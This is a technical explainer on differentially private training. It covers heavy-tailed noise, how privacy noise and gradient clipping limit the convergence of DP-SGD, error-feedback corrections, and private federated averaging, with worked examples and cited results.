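With 60,000 examples, batches of 600, a step size of 0.1 and all other constants equal to 1, the last row comes to more than four billion steps. The privacy loss then stops growing. Up to a constant factor, its final level is what it would be if the noise from the last step alone had to hide a displacement as wide as the whole region. With σ = 4, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 in each coordinate, while the region is 1 wide, so the limit on the privacy loss is finite but far too high to be useful here.

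*It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a nonconvex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the full sequence of intermediate models, so hiding the intermediate models does not always improve privacy. Any proof that it helps for neural networks must therefore use some property that this example lacks. Hiding them is also of limited use in federated learning, where the server sees the updates in every round.

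### Noise with infinite variance

The definition of differential privacy does not require the noise to have finite variance. Noise hides a contribution if a small shift in its distribution changes the probability of every outcome only slightly, and heavy-tailed distributions can meet this condition very well.

The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. If a trainer adds Cauchy noise of scale 4 to a single number with sensitivity 1, the densities with and without one person's contribution never differ by more than 28 percent, so ε is about 0.25 and δ is 0. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 4 gives a δ of about 0.02 at the same ε. It can't reach δ = 0 at any finite ε, because the ratio between the two normal densities grows without limit far from the centre.

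The drawback is that Cauchy noise disrupts training. At scale 4, its magnitude exceeds 100 in about 2.5 percent of draws, and SGD cannot average it away. Stable noise with an index between 1 and 2 is milder because SGD can still converge under it.

In *Differential Privacy of Noisy (S)GD under Heavy-Tailed Perturbations*, Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2024) proved that SGD with stable noise, trained on n examples, is (0, δ)-differentially private with δ of order ln(n)/n. An ε of 0 means that changing one example shifts the probability of any outcome by at most δ. The guarantee does not weaken as training continues, and it holds without clipping or a bounded region.

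Instead of clipping, the theorem requires bounded data and a loss that pulls the parameters back when they move far from the centre. An example's influence may grow with the size of the parameters, but the pull makes very large parameters rare. For mini-batches, the theorem also requires either that each batch contain a large enough share of the data or that every possible example have zero gradient at the same setting of the parameters.

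Şimşekli and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems with ten parameters each. In linear regression with 30,000 examples and δ = 0.1, the required noise scale rose from 0.02 for Gaussian noise to 0.05 for stable noise with index 1.6. Test error was similar for indices above 1.8 and rose gradually as the tails became heavier. In logistic regression with 100,000 examples and δ = 0.25, the scale rose only from 0.009 to 0.012, with no clear loss of accuracy.

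These values of δ are too large for real use. An algorithm that picks one record at random and publishes it in full is (0, 1/n)-differentially private, because each record has only a 1/n chance of exposure. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ below 1/n, and a bound of order ln(n)/n does not meet that standard.

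## How does privacy noise limit convergence?

The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD always has a finite variance, so the standard convergence proof applies as long as clipping leaves the gradients unchanged. But under a fixed privacy budget, a longer run needs stronger noise at every step, which limits accuracy in a way that extra steps cannot overcome. Clipping can add a second error by moving the point where training settles.

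### From a variance bound to a privacy budget

Squaring the noise level in the calibration formula of Abadi and colleagues and adding up the d coordinates gives the total variance of the privacy noise on the averaged gradient:

V = c²·d·C²·T·ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²)

The batch size cancels, as before. Solving for ε shows how much privacy a given variance buys:

ε = c·C·√(d·T·ln(1/δ))/(n·√V)

With a million examples, a million parameters, C = 1, δ = 10⁻⁷, c = 1.5 and 10,000 steps, V is about 0.36 when ε = 1. Capping the variance at a quarter of that, 0.09, raises ε to 2. For a fixed number of steps, a lower cap speeds up convergence but weakens the privacy protection.

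The trainer could use the extra speed to stop earlier and save some of the privacy budget. For nonconvex losses, the number of steps T needed to reach a given gradient length is proportional to the variance V. If privacy noise is the only noise, cutting V to a quarter therefore cuts T to a quarter as well. Since ε depends on the ratio T/V, it returns to 1. The target accuracy therefore determines ε, whatever V the trainer chooses.

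### Why extra steps stop helping

The same result follows from the convergence bound for smooth nonconvex losses. If V₀ is the variance from sampling, the bound becomes

(1/T)·Σ E‖∇F(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηL(V₀ + V)

Since V is proportional to T, it can be written as V = K·T, where K = c²·d·C²·ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²) does not depend on the length of the run. The privacy term is then (ηT)·L·K. A larger product ηT lowers the first term of the bound and raises the privacy term by the same factor. Their sum is smallest at ηT = √(2Δ/(LK)), where it equals

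√(8ΔLK) = c·C·√(8ΔL·d·ln(1/δ))/(n·ε)

This error floor depends on neither T nor η. In the case with a million examples and a million parameters, and with Δ = L = 1, the floor is about 0.017 for the squared gradient, or a gradient length of 0.13. The best product ηT is about 235, so the best step size is 0.0235 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.000235 for a run of a million. In the longer run, V is 36 instead of 0.36, which cancels the benefit of the smaller steps.

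Extra steps still reduce the effect of sampling noise, because V₀ doesn't grow with T. Once V is much larger than V₀, taking more steps helps only a little.

For the loss ½‖x‖², we can calculate the same effect exactly. With steps of 1/t, the parameters after T steps equal minus the average of the T noise draws. If privacy noise is the only noise, their expected squared distance from the minimum is V/T, which equals K for every T. Taking ten times as many steps averages ten times as many draws, but each draw has ten times the variance.

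Mukherjee and Liu (2025) prove in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* that, with suitably shrinking steps, the smallest gradient along a run of DP-SGD tends to zero with probability one. This seems to conflict with the limit described above, but they keep the noise at each step constant however long the run lasts. Their privacy condition covers only a single update, so the ε of the whole run grows without limit as the number of steps T increases, at least as fast as √T. Because DP-SGD clips gradients, they also have to assume that the average direction of the example gradients agrees with the true gradient.

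According to Avdiukhin and colleagues, the standard rate for the gradient length in private training is d^(1/4)/√(nε), the square root of the floor above. They prove that DP-SGD reaches this level at points that are close to local minima. The gradient is also small at saddle points, but noise pushes the parameters away from them, and privacy requires more than enough noise to do this.

This floor applies to DP-SGD, but other private algorithms for nonconvex losses can do better. Some are private versions of SpiderBoost, a method that compares the gradients of the same examples at successive points. Avdiukhin and colleagues note that such algorithms are designed to reach optimal or nearly optimal rates but that engineers rarely use them.

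### What no private algorithm can beat

For convex losses, there is a matching lower limit for every private algorithm. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, assume that no example's gradient is longer than G and that the parameters stay in a convex region of diameter D. They state their results for the sum of the losses. Dividing by n gives the average loss, for which noisy SGD comes within

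G·D·√d/(n·ε)

of the minimum, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm takes T = n² steps and uses one random example in each. With this many steps, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about G/ε, again apart from logarithmic factors, so the noise vector has a length of about G√d/ε. The standard error bound for convex losses is D times the typical length of the gradient estimate, divided by √T. Since √T = n, this gives the result above. Taking n² steps is equivalent to n passes over the data, so a million examples require a trillion gradients. Bassily and colleagues point out that even non-private gradient-based methods need about n² gradients to bring the average loss within order 1/n of the minimum.

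Bassily and colleagues also prove that no (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm can guarantee a smaller order of error. In the hard cases they use, each person's record is a list of d answers, coded as +1/√d for yes and −1/√d for no. The loss for record a is −⟨a, x⟩, with x restricted to a ball, so the best x points in the direction of the average record. A good solution therefore reveals the approximate balance of yes and no answers to all d questions. Earlier work had shown how much error a private algorithm must make when it publishes that many averages, and Bassily and colleagues apply this limit to optimisation.

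With a million examples, a million parameters and ε = 1, the limit is about 0.001·GD. This is still a useful guarantee, because the average loss can never be more than GD above its minimum. With δ = 0, the limit becomes GD·d/(nε), which is as large as GD in this example and so guarantees nothing. The best algorithm for δ = 0 picks x at random from the whole region, with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss rises, rather than using a form of SGD.

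The lower limits on error apply even when the trainer releases only the final output. Proofs described earlier show that the privacy loss can stop growing if the trainer hides the intermediate models and keeps the parameters in a bounded region. Liang and colleagues add that a smaller region can improve both privacy and accuracy under certain conditions. For convex losses, though, hiding the intermediate models cannot bring the worst-case error below the limit of Bassily and colleagues.

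If the losses are strongly convex with constant μ, the error floor of noisy SGD drops to order G²·d/(μn²ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. With G = D = μ = ε = 1, a million examples and a million parameters, this is about 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.001 without strong convexity. Bassily and colleagues prove a matching lower bound when μ is of constant size.

The table shows how each change affects the noise and the floors if everything else stays the same. It leaves out the error from clipping.

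| Change | Variance V | Floor for the squared gradient, or for a convex loss | Floor for a strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the ε | 4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Twice the data | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 100 times the parameters | 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 4 times the steps | 4 times | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Halving ε and doubling the amount of data therefore leaves every entry where it was.

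These floors apply to the loss on the training data. On new data, a model also has an unavoidable error of order 1/√n, even without privacy, because the training set is only a sample. Bassily and colleagues show this for generalised linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. The privacy error √d/(nε) is smaller than 1/√n if d is below nε². With a million examples and ε = 1, such models with fewer than a million parameters would therefore lose little accuracy on new data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is 10,000 parameters.

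### When the number of parameters matters less

The factor d appears because DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate and the worst-case analysis assumes that the loss is sensitive to all of them. On a quadratic loss, noise of standard deviation s in each coordinate raises the expected loss in one step by

(η²s²/2)·(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d)

where hⱼ is the curvature in direction j. The general bound replaces every hⱼ with the largest curvature L, so the sum becomes d·L. Suppose a model has a million parameters but the loss has curvature 1 in only 100 directions and is flat in the rest. Privacy noise then does no more damage than in a model with 100 parameters.

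Generalised linear models have some of this structure. Noise in the parameters shifts the prediction for a record φ by a random amount with standard deviation s·‖φ‖, regardless of the number of parameters. Bassily and colleagues cite a proof by Prateek Jain and Abhradeep Thakurta that the error for these models need not depend on d if the trainer adds a strongly convex penalty and leaves the parameters unrestricted. This is consistent with the lower limit, which relies on a bounded parameter region.

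Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, calculate the loss of noisy SGD more precisely for linear regression without clipping. They assume a single pass over the data and similar, large numbers of parameters and examples. The loss then follows a nearly deterministic curve, which they split into the loss that noise-free training would have, the loss from sampling and the loss from privacy noise. Each direction contributes to the privacy-noise loss in proportion to its curvature.

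The privacy noise also makes the sampling noise stronger. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the penalty is negligible and γ is the step size times the number of parameters. With a constant step size, the equation of Lin and colleagues settles at a loss of

(P* + γs²/4)/(1 − γ/2)

where P* is the lowest possible loss and s is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each coordinate. With P* = 0, γ = 1 and s = 1, the loss is 0.5. The privacy noise causes only 0.25 of this directly. The rest arises because it keeps the model away from the perfect fit, where the examples would agree and the sampling noise would vanish.

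### Speed and final error

Privacy noise can slow training or raise the error at which it stalls, depending on the optimiser. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues compared DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which computes the same noisy gradient but uses only the sign of each coordinate. DP-SignSGD is a simple stand-in for DP-Adam, the private version of Adam. They approximated both methods by continuous random processes and studied the effect of changing ε while keeping the step size, threshold, batch size and number of steps fixed.

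If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and no gradient needs clipping, DP-SGD approaches its floor at a speed that does not depend on ε, because zero-mean noise leaves the average step unchanged. The floor is proportional to (ηL/μ)(V₀ + V). When privacy noise dominates, the floor grows like 1/ε², so lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 raises it 100-fold.

Noise affects the sign method differently, by changing how often the sign is right. If the true slope is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the noisy slope is positive 54 percent of the time, so the parameter moves an average of 0.08η in the right direction. Doubling the noise lowers these figures to 52 percent and 0.04η. Training speed is therefore inversely proportional to the noise, which makes it proportional to ε. But each parameter moves by exactly η in every step, however strong the noise is. Since the error each step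 adds stays the same while progress slows, the floor grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

On the loss x²/2, SGD settles at a variance of about ηs²/2 when η is small, while the sign method settles at a variance of about 0.63ηs if s is large compared with x. Doubling s therefore quadruples the variance for SGD but only doubles it for the sign method.

At fixed settings, the sign method has the lower floor at every ε if the sampling variance in each coordinate of a single example's gradient is at least the batch size. If the variance is smaller, the sign method has the lower floor only when ε is below a threshold. Above the threshold, DP-SGD has the lower floor, but the sign method approaches its floor faster.

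Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues tested these predictions on a quadratic loss, where the measured floors matched the formulas. They also trained logistic regression on IMDB film reviews and on data from the programming forum Stack Overflow. On both datasets, the final loss scaled as 1/ε² for DP-SGD and as 1/ε for the sign method. When DP-SGD converged, its speed did not depend on ε, but it diverged when ε was very small. The sign method and DP-Adam became slower but never diverged as drastically. When the batch size on IMDB rose from 48 to 80, the threshold for ε fell, as the theory predicts.

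Retuning the step size removes most of this difference, leaving the two methods with floors of the same order. In the bound for DP-SGD, a lower ε raises only the noise term, so the best step size η shrinks in proportion to ε for a given number of steps. The floor for the squared gradient then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For the sign method, a lower ε raises both terms of the bound by the same factor, so the best step size does not change.

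In the experiments, however, DP-SGD at first performed worse than the sign method and DP-Adam at small ε, even after tuning, because the grid of step sizes didn't include small enough values. It matched them after a second search over a wider grid. The main advantage of the sign method and DP-Adam is therefore that one step size works at many privacy levels, which saves computation and privacy budget.

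### Clipping moves the solution

So far, the true gradient and each example's gradient have always been shorter than C. When some are longer, DP-SGD settles where the clipped gradients cancel, which may be far from the point where the true gradient is zero.

Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the loss on a value a is ½(x − a)². The best x is the average, 2, where the four gradients are 2, 2, 2 and −6 and add up to zero. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1, 1 and −1, so their average is 0.5 and DP-SGD moves away from the solution. It settles around x = 1/3, where the clipped gradients are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and −1 and add up to zero, although the true gradient is −5/3.

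Raising C to 3 moves the resting point to 1, and at C = 6 it reaches the correct value of 2. As C approaches zero, the resting point approaches 0, which is the median of the data rather than the mean. Smaller steps or larger batches don't help, because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging. The four-point dataset also violates Mukherjee and Liu's direction assumption, because at x = 1 three of the four gradients point in the opposite direction from the true gradient.

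Clipping most reduces the influence of examples like the 8, whose large gradients oppose most of the others. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) cites earlier measurements in which underrepresented classes had longer gradients, so DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

Koloskova and colleagues also determined how large this error can be. Let ν² be the variance of a single example's gradient. They prove that SGD with clipping reaches a point where the gradient has length of order

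min{ν, ν²/C}

plus terms that vanish with small enough steps and a long enough run. The second expression has a short explanation. Where the true gradient is shorter than C/2, clipping affects an example only if its noise ξ is longer than C/2. The amount removed is then less than ‖ξ‖, which is less than 2‖ξ‖²/C. On average, clipping therefore removes at most 2ν²/C.

No analysis can improve on this order if it assumes only smoothness and a variance bound. In the example above, a threshold of 6 removed the error, but the error returns if the outlier is rarer and larger. Ten zeros and one 12 have almost the same variance as the earlier data. Their average is 1.09, but with C = 6, DP-SGD settles around 0.6, where ten gradients of 0.6 cancel one clipped gradient of −6. For any threshold, there is a data set with the same variance and an outlier large enough to cause such an error.

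Koloskova and colleagues showed the effect on a quadratic loss with 100 parameters and skewed noise, and on logistic regression. Smaller steps led to smaller gradients only when the gradients were not clipped.

Clipping shifts the solution only if the gradients there are skewed. In the earlier problem with numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7, the gradients at the solution are 3, 2, −2 and −3. Clipping shortens both sides equally, so x = 4 remains a resting point at every threshold. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, bound the clipping error by how far the gradient distribution is from a symmetric one. They found that gradients during private training were close to symmetric, which helps explain why DP-SGD often works well despite the worst-case theory.

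### Choosing the clipping threshold

A lower threshold reduces the privacy noise, since V is proportional to C², but it can increase the bias, so the best threshold balances the two.

In the case with a million examples and a million parameters, the privacy floor for the squared gradient is about 0.017·C. If ν = 1 and the clipping threshold C is at least 1, the squared clipping error is of order 1/C². The table adds these two terms and ignores unknown constant factors.

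| Threshold C | From privacy noise | From clipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.0025 | 0.34 |

The total is lowest at a threshold C of about 4.9. Strengthening privacy by lowering ε to 0.5 doubles the noise at every threshold. The best C then drops to about 3.9, which increases the bias, and the lowest total rises from 0.125 to 0.20.

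The lowest total error is proportional to (√d/(nε))^(2/3), which is worse than the floor without clipping error. This is a worst-case estimate. With nearly symmetric gradients, the clipping error would be much smaller and a lower threshold would be better.

Heavy-tailed sampling noise worsens the conflict, because the earlier guarantees for clipped SGD rely on a clipping threshold C that grows with the number of steps T. For convex losses and noise with a finite p-th moment, C is roughly proportional to T^(1/p). With p = 1.5, a run 1,000 times as long needs a threshold 100 times as high, which also raises the error floor from privacy noise 100-fold.

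*Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) analyses DP-SGD with a fixed clipping threshold instead. With a fixed threshold, DP-SGD approaches its error floor at a rate of about 1/√T for every p above 1. With a growing threshold, it converges exactly at a rate of 1/T^(1−1/p), which is 1/T^(1/3) for p = 1.5. The paper's guarantee holds for all but a small fraction of runs, and shrinking that fraction adds only logarithmic factors.

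The drawback of the faster rate is that the error stops falling at the floor. For convex losses and a high enough clipping threshold C, clipping contributes about R·ν^p/C^(p−1) to the floor, where R is an upper limit on the starting distance from the minimum and ν^p now bounds the p-th moment of the gradient noise. When the privacy noise is calibrated for a finite data set, it contributes about R·C·√d/(nε), ignoring logarithmic factors.

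Balancing the clipping error against the privacy noise gives an error floor proportional to (√d/(nε))^(1−1/p). Halving this floor takes four times as much data if the variance is finite (p = 2) and eight times as much if p = 1.5. If clipping caused no error, twice as much would be enough.

### Correcting the clipping error

Chen and colleagues developed a correction based on random perturbations, which provably works even for very asymmetric gradients. Another approach keeps track of what clipping has removed and returns it later. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, use this idea, known as error feedback, in a method called DiceSGD. It stores a vector e, which starts at zero, and repeats these steps:

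1. Clip each example's gradient to length C₁ and average the results over the batch.
2. Clip e to length C₂ and add it to the average.
3. Add privacy noise and update the parameters.
4. Add to e the difference between the unclipped average gradient and the update direction before noise.

With the data 0, 0, 0 and 8 and C₁ = C₂ = 1, ordinary DP-SGD settles around x = 1/3. There the clipped gradients cancel, but the unclipped gradients average −5/3, so the stored error e becomes −5/3. In the next step, DiceSGD clips e to −1 and adds it to the average clipped gradient, which moves x towards 2. Once x reaches 2 and e settles at −0.5, e cancels the average clipped gradient of +0.5. If C₂ is at least C₁, a point with zero true gradient can always be a resting point in this way.

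DiceSGD needs somewhat more noise than DP-SGD because e contains information from earlier gradients and influences later updates, even though the trainer never publishes it. Zhang, Bu and colleagues prove that the noise needs to grow only by a constant factor and that the clipping error disappears for smooth nonconvex losses.

Their proof relies on strong assumptions, however. It requires C₂ to exceed 3C₁ by an amount that depends on the sampling noise, although they found that C₂ = C₁ usually worked best in practice. It also requires a bounded true gradient and a limit on how far any single example's gradient can be from it. The outliers in the worst-case examples of Koloskova and colleagues have no such limit.

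With privacy parameters ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they fine-tuned an image classifier that others had trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Both private methods used a variant of Adam.

| Data | Threshold | Private training with clipping | DiceSGD | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 79.0% | 86.3% | 92.0% |
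| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 78.9% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

DiceSGD closed more than half of the accuracy gap between private and non-private training in all four cases, despite its stronger noise. This suggests that clipping caused much of the accuracy loss in these tests. DiceSGD also scored higher than ordinary private training in fine-tuning GPT-2.

Some trainers set the clipping threshold to a quantile of the current gradient lengths, such as the median, instead of choosing a fixed value. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, proves that any fixed quantile leaves a clipping error. Changing the quantile and the step size on a suitable schedule removes the error, even under heavy-tailed noise. Shulgin also combines error feedback with a smooth form of normalisation for private training across several machines. The guarantee for this method does not require bounded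 gradients.

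## What changes in federated learning?

Participants in federated learning, called clients, keep their own data. A client may take many SGD steps before sending results to the server, which it may not trust. These differences from central training affect what the privacy guarantee covers, how much noise it needs and how well training converges.

### One round of private federated averaging

Most federated training builds on federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Google researchers introduced in 2016. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, analyse a private version. With N clients in total, one round goes as follows:

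1. The server picks P clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them takes Q SGD steps of size η on its own data.
3. Each client computes its update, the difference between its new model and the one it received, and clips the whole update to length C.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates. Either the server or the clients add Gaussian noise, so that every coordinate of the sum carries noise with standard deviation σC.
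5. The server divides the sum by P, multiplies it by a step size of its own and adds the result to the model.

Suppose one client holds the numbers 1 and 2 from the earlier toy problem, and another holds 6 and 7. Both start from x = 10 and take two full gradient steps of size 0.1 on their own data, which brings them to 8.385 and 9.335. Their updates are −1.615 and −0.665. With C = 1, clipping turns these into −1 and −0.665, which add up to −1.665. If the noise added to this sum is +0.4, dividing by the two clients gives an average of −0.63, and a server step size of 1 moves the model to 9.37.

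Removing one client changes the sum of clipped updates by at most C, no matter how many examples the client holds or how many local steps it takes. The privacy guarantee therefore covers all the client's data on the device, and if each device belongs to one person, the privacy unit is the user.

A guarantee for single examples would mean much less on a phone. Someone who has typed 500 sentences, each protected with ε = 0.1, might have an ε of 50 for all of them together. But it makes sense for a hospital with thousands of patients to protect each record, which it does by clipping every record's gradient and adding noise during its local steps, as in DP-SGD.

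User-level protection needs many users, because the noise formula now counts clients instead of examples. If a million examples are spread across 10,000 phones, the number in the formula is 10,000. In the earlier case with a million parameters, this raises the error floor for the squared gradient from 0.017 to 1.7, if the clipping threshold stays the same relative to the gradients.

The clients must clip their updates rather than their finished models. For example, if three clients have losses ½(x − b)² with b = −0.5, −0.5 and 7, the best x is 2. But if each client clips its model to length 1, the average can never exceed 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, for any fixed threshold, clipping models can prevent convergence.

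They also measured how clipping updates to half their average length, without adding noise, affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with all classes spread evenly over the clients, ResNet-18 lost 0.5 points of accuracy and the older network AlexNet lost 4.8. When the clients had different mixes of classes, they lost 1.6 and 7.3 points, respectively. ResNet-18 lost less accuracy because its clients produced updates of similar length, so clipping shortened them all by a similar factor.

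Noise, by contrast, reduced accuracy more in the larger network. In a test on handwritten digits with 1,920 clients, noise for ε = 1.5 reduced accuracy by a further 0.2 to 1.6 points in three smaller networks. ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, lost 3.8 points even with the weaker noise used for ε = 5.

### Who adds the noise?

Suppose 10,000 clients take part in a round. If they trust the server, they can send their clipped updates as they are, and the server adds noise of standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum. The server then divides by 10,000, so the noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation σC/10,000.

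A client that trusts nobody has to add the full noise, σC, to its own update before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. The variances from all 10,000 clients add up, so the noise on the average has 10,000 times the variance and 100 times the standard deviation that a trusted server would need. *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, which lets every phone set its own ε.

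Secure aggregation can close this gap. It is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If their values are 5 and 3 and the random number is 57, they send 62 and −54, and the server obtains the correct sum, 8. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so a masked value looks random on its own.

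With secure aggregation over 10,000 clients, each client needs to add only 1/10,000 of the required noise variance. That much noise would barely protect a single update, but the noise in the sum has the full variance.

| Who adds the noise | Noise from each client | Noise on the average | Whom a client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | None | σC/10,000 | The server |
| Each client alone | σC | σC/100 | Nobody |
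| All clients jointly | σC/100 | σC/10,000 | The protocol, and enough other clients to add their share |

If 1,000 of the 10,000 clients drop out or leave out their noise, the total noise variance falls 10 percent short of its target. Clients can prepare for this by each adding noise with about 11 percent more variance.

An untrusted server also worsens the best possible convergence rate. *Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Reshef and Levy, 2024) considers M organisations with n examples each and protects single examples. For convex losses, the error from privacy is of order √d/(εnM) with a trusted server and √d/(εn√M) with an untrusted one. With 10,000 organisations, the error from privacy is 100 times as large if the server is untrusted.

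Andrew Lowy and Meisam Razaviyayn had already shown that no method can improve on these rates, but their method needs computation proportional to the 3/2 power of the total number of examples. Reshef and Levy's method needs computation that grows only linearly, so for a million examples it needs about a thousandth as much, ignoring constants. It also reaches the same rates when the organisations' data differ.

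### One bound for all the errors

Local steps cause an error, called client drift, that central SGD doesn't have. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three clients, whose losses are ½(x − 4)², ½(2x − 1)² and ½(6x + 1)². The average loss is lowest at x = 0, and FedAvg can settle there if each client takes one step per round. With very many local steps, each client reaches its own minimum, at 4, 1/2 or −1/6, and the average of these is about 1.44. Clipping can reduce the drift. With C = 1, the client whose minimum is at 4 has less influence, and the model settles at 2/3.

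The errors from local steps, differences between clients, client sampling and privacy noise all enter one bound. Let ν² be the variance of a client's stochastic gradient, and let ζ² limit the squared difference between any client's true gradient and the average over all clients. Write α for the product of the server's step size, η and Q, which is the total step size of a round. For L = 1, small enough steps and no clipping error, and up to constant factors,

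(1/T)·Σ E‖∇F(xₜ)‖² ≤ Δ/(αT) + η²Q(ν² + Qζ²) + α·[ν²/(PQ) + (ζ²/P)·(N − P)/(N − 1) + V]

T is now the number of rounds, and V is the total variance of the privacy noise on the average update, divided by (ηQ)² to put it on the scale of a gradient. The term η²Q(ν² + Qζ²) is the error from client drift. It grows as Q² if the clients' data differ, but smaller local steps reduce it. The terms in square brackets are the variances from local sampling, client sampling and privacy noise, and they act like the noise in ordinary SGD.

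Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of this form without the client-sampling term, but that term is necessary. If the server picks one client per round and that client takes a single exact gradient step, FedAvg is the same as SGD on randomly chosen examples, and its error floor is proportional to the step size. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) includes the factor (N − P)/(N − 1), which is zero when every client takes part. For training without privacy noise, the paper proves convergence under the ABC condition, so it needs no fixed limit ζ² on the differences between clients. In its bound, extra local steps do not amplify the error from client sampling.

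In one example, 1,000 of 10,000 clients take part in each round, and the model has 10,000 parameters. Each client takes ten local steps of size 0.01, the server's step size is 1, and ν = ζ = Δ = 1. For 1,000 rounds with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, c = 1.5 and a threshold of C = ηQ, V is about 2.6. The privacy noise then adds 0.26 to the bound, and the other terms together add about 0.02.

With the best settings, the privacy error is of order √d/(Nε), up to logarithmic factors. This is the same as for DP-SGD, with clients in place of examples. Local steps reduce communication and average out some of the sampling noise, but they do not reduce this error.

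Proofs for private FedAvg usually assume bounded gradients or a fixed ζ. Even quadratic losses with different curvatures can violate both assumptions. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids them. It extends the earlier combination of error feedback and smooth normalisation to several local steps and partial participation. Its bound measures the difference between clients by how far the minimum of the average loss exceeds the average of the clients' minimum losses.

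In a test of this method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, a model reached about 65 percent accuracy after some 1,200 transmissions when a quarter of the clients sent updates in each round. When all clients sent updates, it needed almost 4,500 transmissions but fewer rounds. Partial participation reduces only communication, since every client computes an update in every round, whether or not it sends one.

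*Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (Pautrel, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to models whose parameters must satisfy exact constraints. For example, a 20 × 10 matrix whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another has 200 entries but only 145 degrees of freedom. The method projects the noise onto the directions that the constraints allow, so the main privacy term depends on 145 instead of 200. Tighter privacy accounting made a larger difference than the projection in the experiments, where the method needed only a fifth to a sixth of the noise that the closest earlier method used for the same privacy budget.

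### Why too many rounds can hurt

Under a fixed privacy budget, V is proportional to the number of rounds T. Smaller steps can make up for this in theory, but many trainers choose the step size first and then decide how long to train. In the example above, with α = 0.1, the two terms that depend on T are:

| Rounds | Δ/(αT) | From privacy noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
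| 200 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The best choice is about 200 rounds. Lowering α to 0.02 would return the total for 1,000 rounds to 0.10, but the extra 800 rounds of communication would then bring no benefit.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave an early version of this result. They bound the remaining error after T rounds by

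r^T·Θ + (κ₁T/ε + κ₀T²/ε²)(1 − r^T)

where Θ is the error at the start, r is below 1 when training converges, and κ₁ and κ₀ depend on the loss and the data. The first term falls with T and the second grows, so some number of rounds is best.

Their noise grows faster than necessary because they split ε evenly over the rounds. For 100 rounds, this makes the standard deviation 100 times what a single round would need, whereas a factor of about 10 is enough under modern privacy accounting. With the larger noise, smaller steps could no longer compensate for extra rounds.

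In one set of simulations with 50 clients and handwritten digits, the loss first fell and then rose as the number of rounds increased. But the simulations used values of ε between 50 and 100, which are too large to guarantee meaningful privacy, and clipped whole models.

Talaei and Izadi (2024), in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"*, call the bound incorrect because the proof replaces the squared gradient with a smaller quantity, 2l times the remaining error, where l is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant. But the squared gradient's coefficient in the proof is negative whenever r is below 1, so replacing the squared gradient with something smaller makes the whole expression larger, which is allowed in an upper bound. The objection therefore applies only when r is at least 1, and in that case the bound doesn't shrink anyway.

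For strongly convex losses, the best number of rounds can be very low. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Auddy, Peng and Paul, 2026) studies a method in which each client sends a noisy gradient in every round. The starting error shrinks by a constant factor per round, while the error from the privacy noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if the total error after K rounds is 3·(4/9)^K + 0.001·K, it equals 0.057 after five rounds, 0.011 after ten and 0.10 after 100. In the paper's simulations with Poisson and logistic regression, the error also fell at first and rose later.

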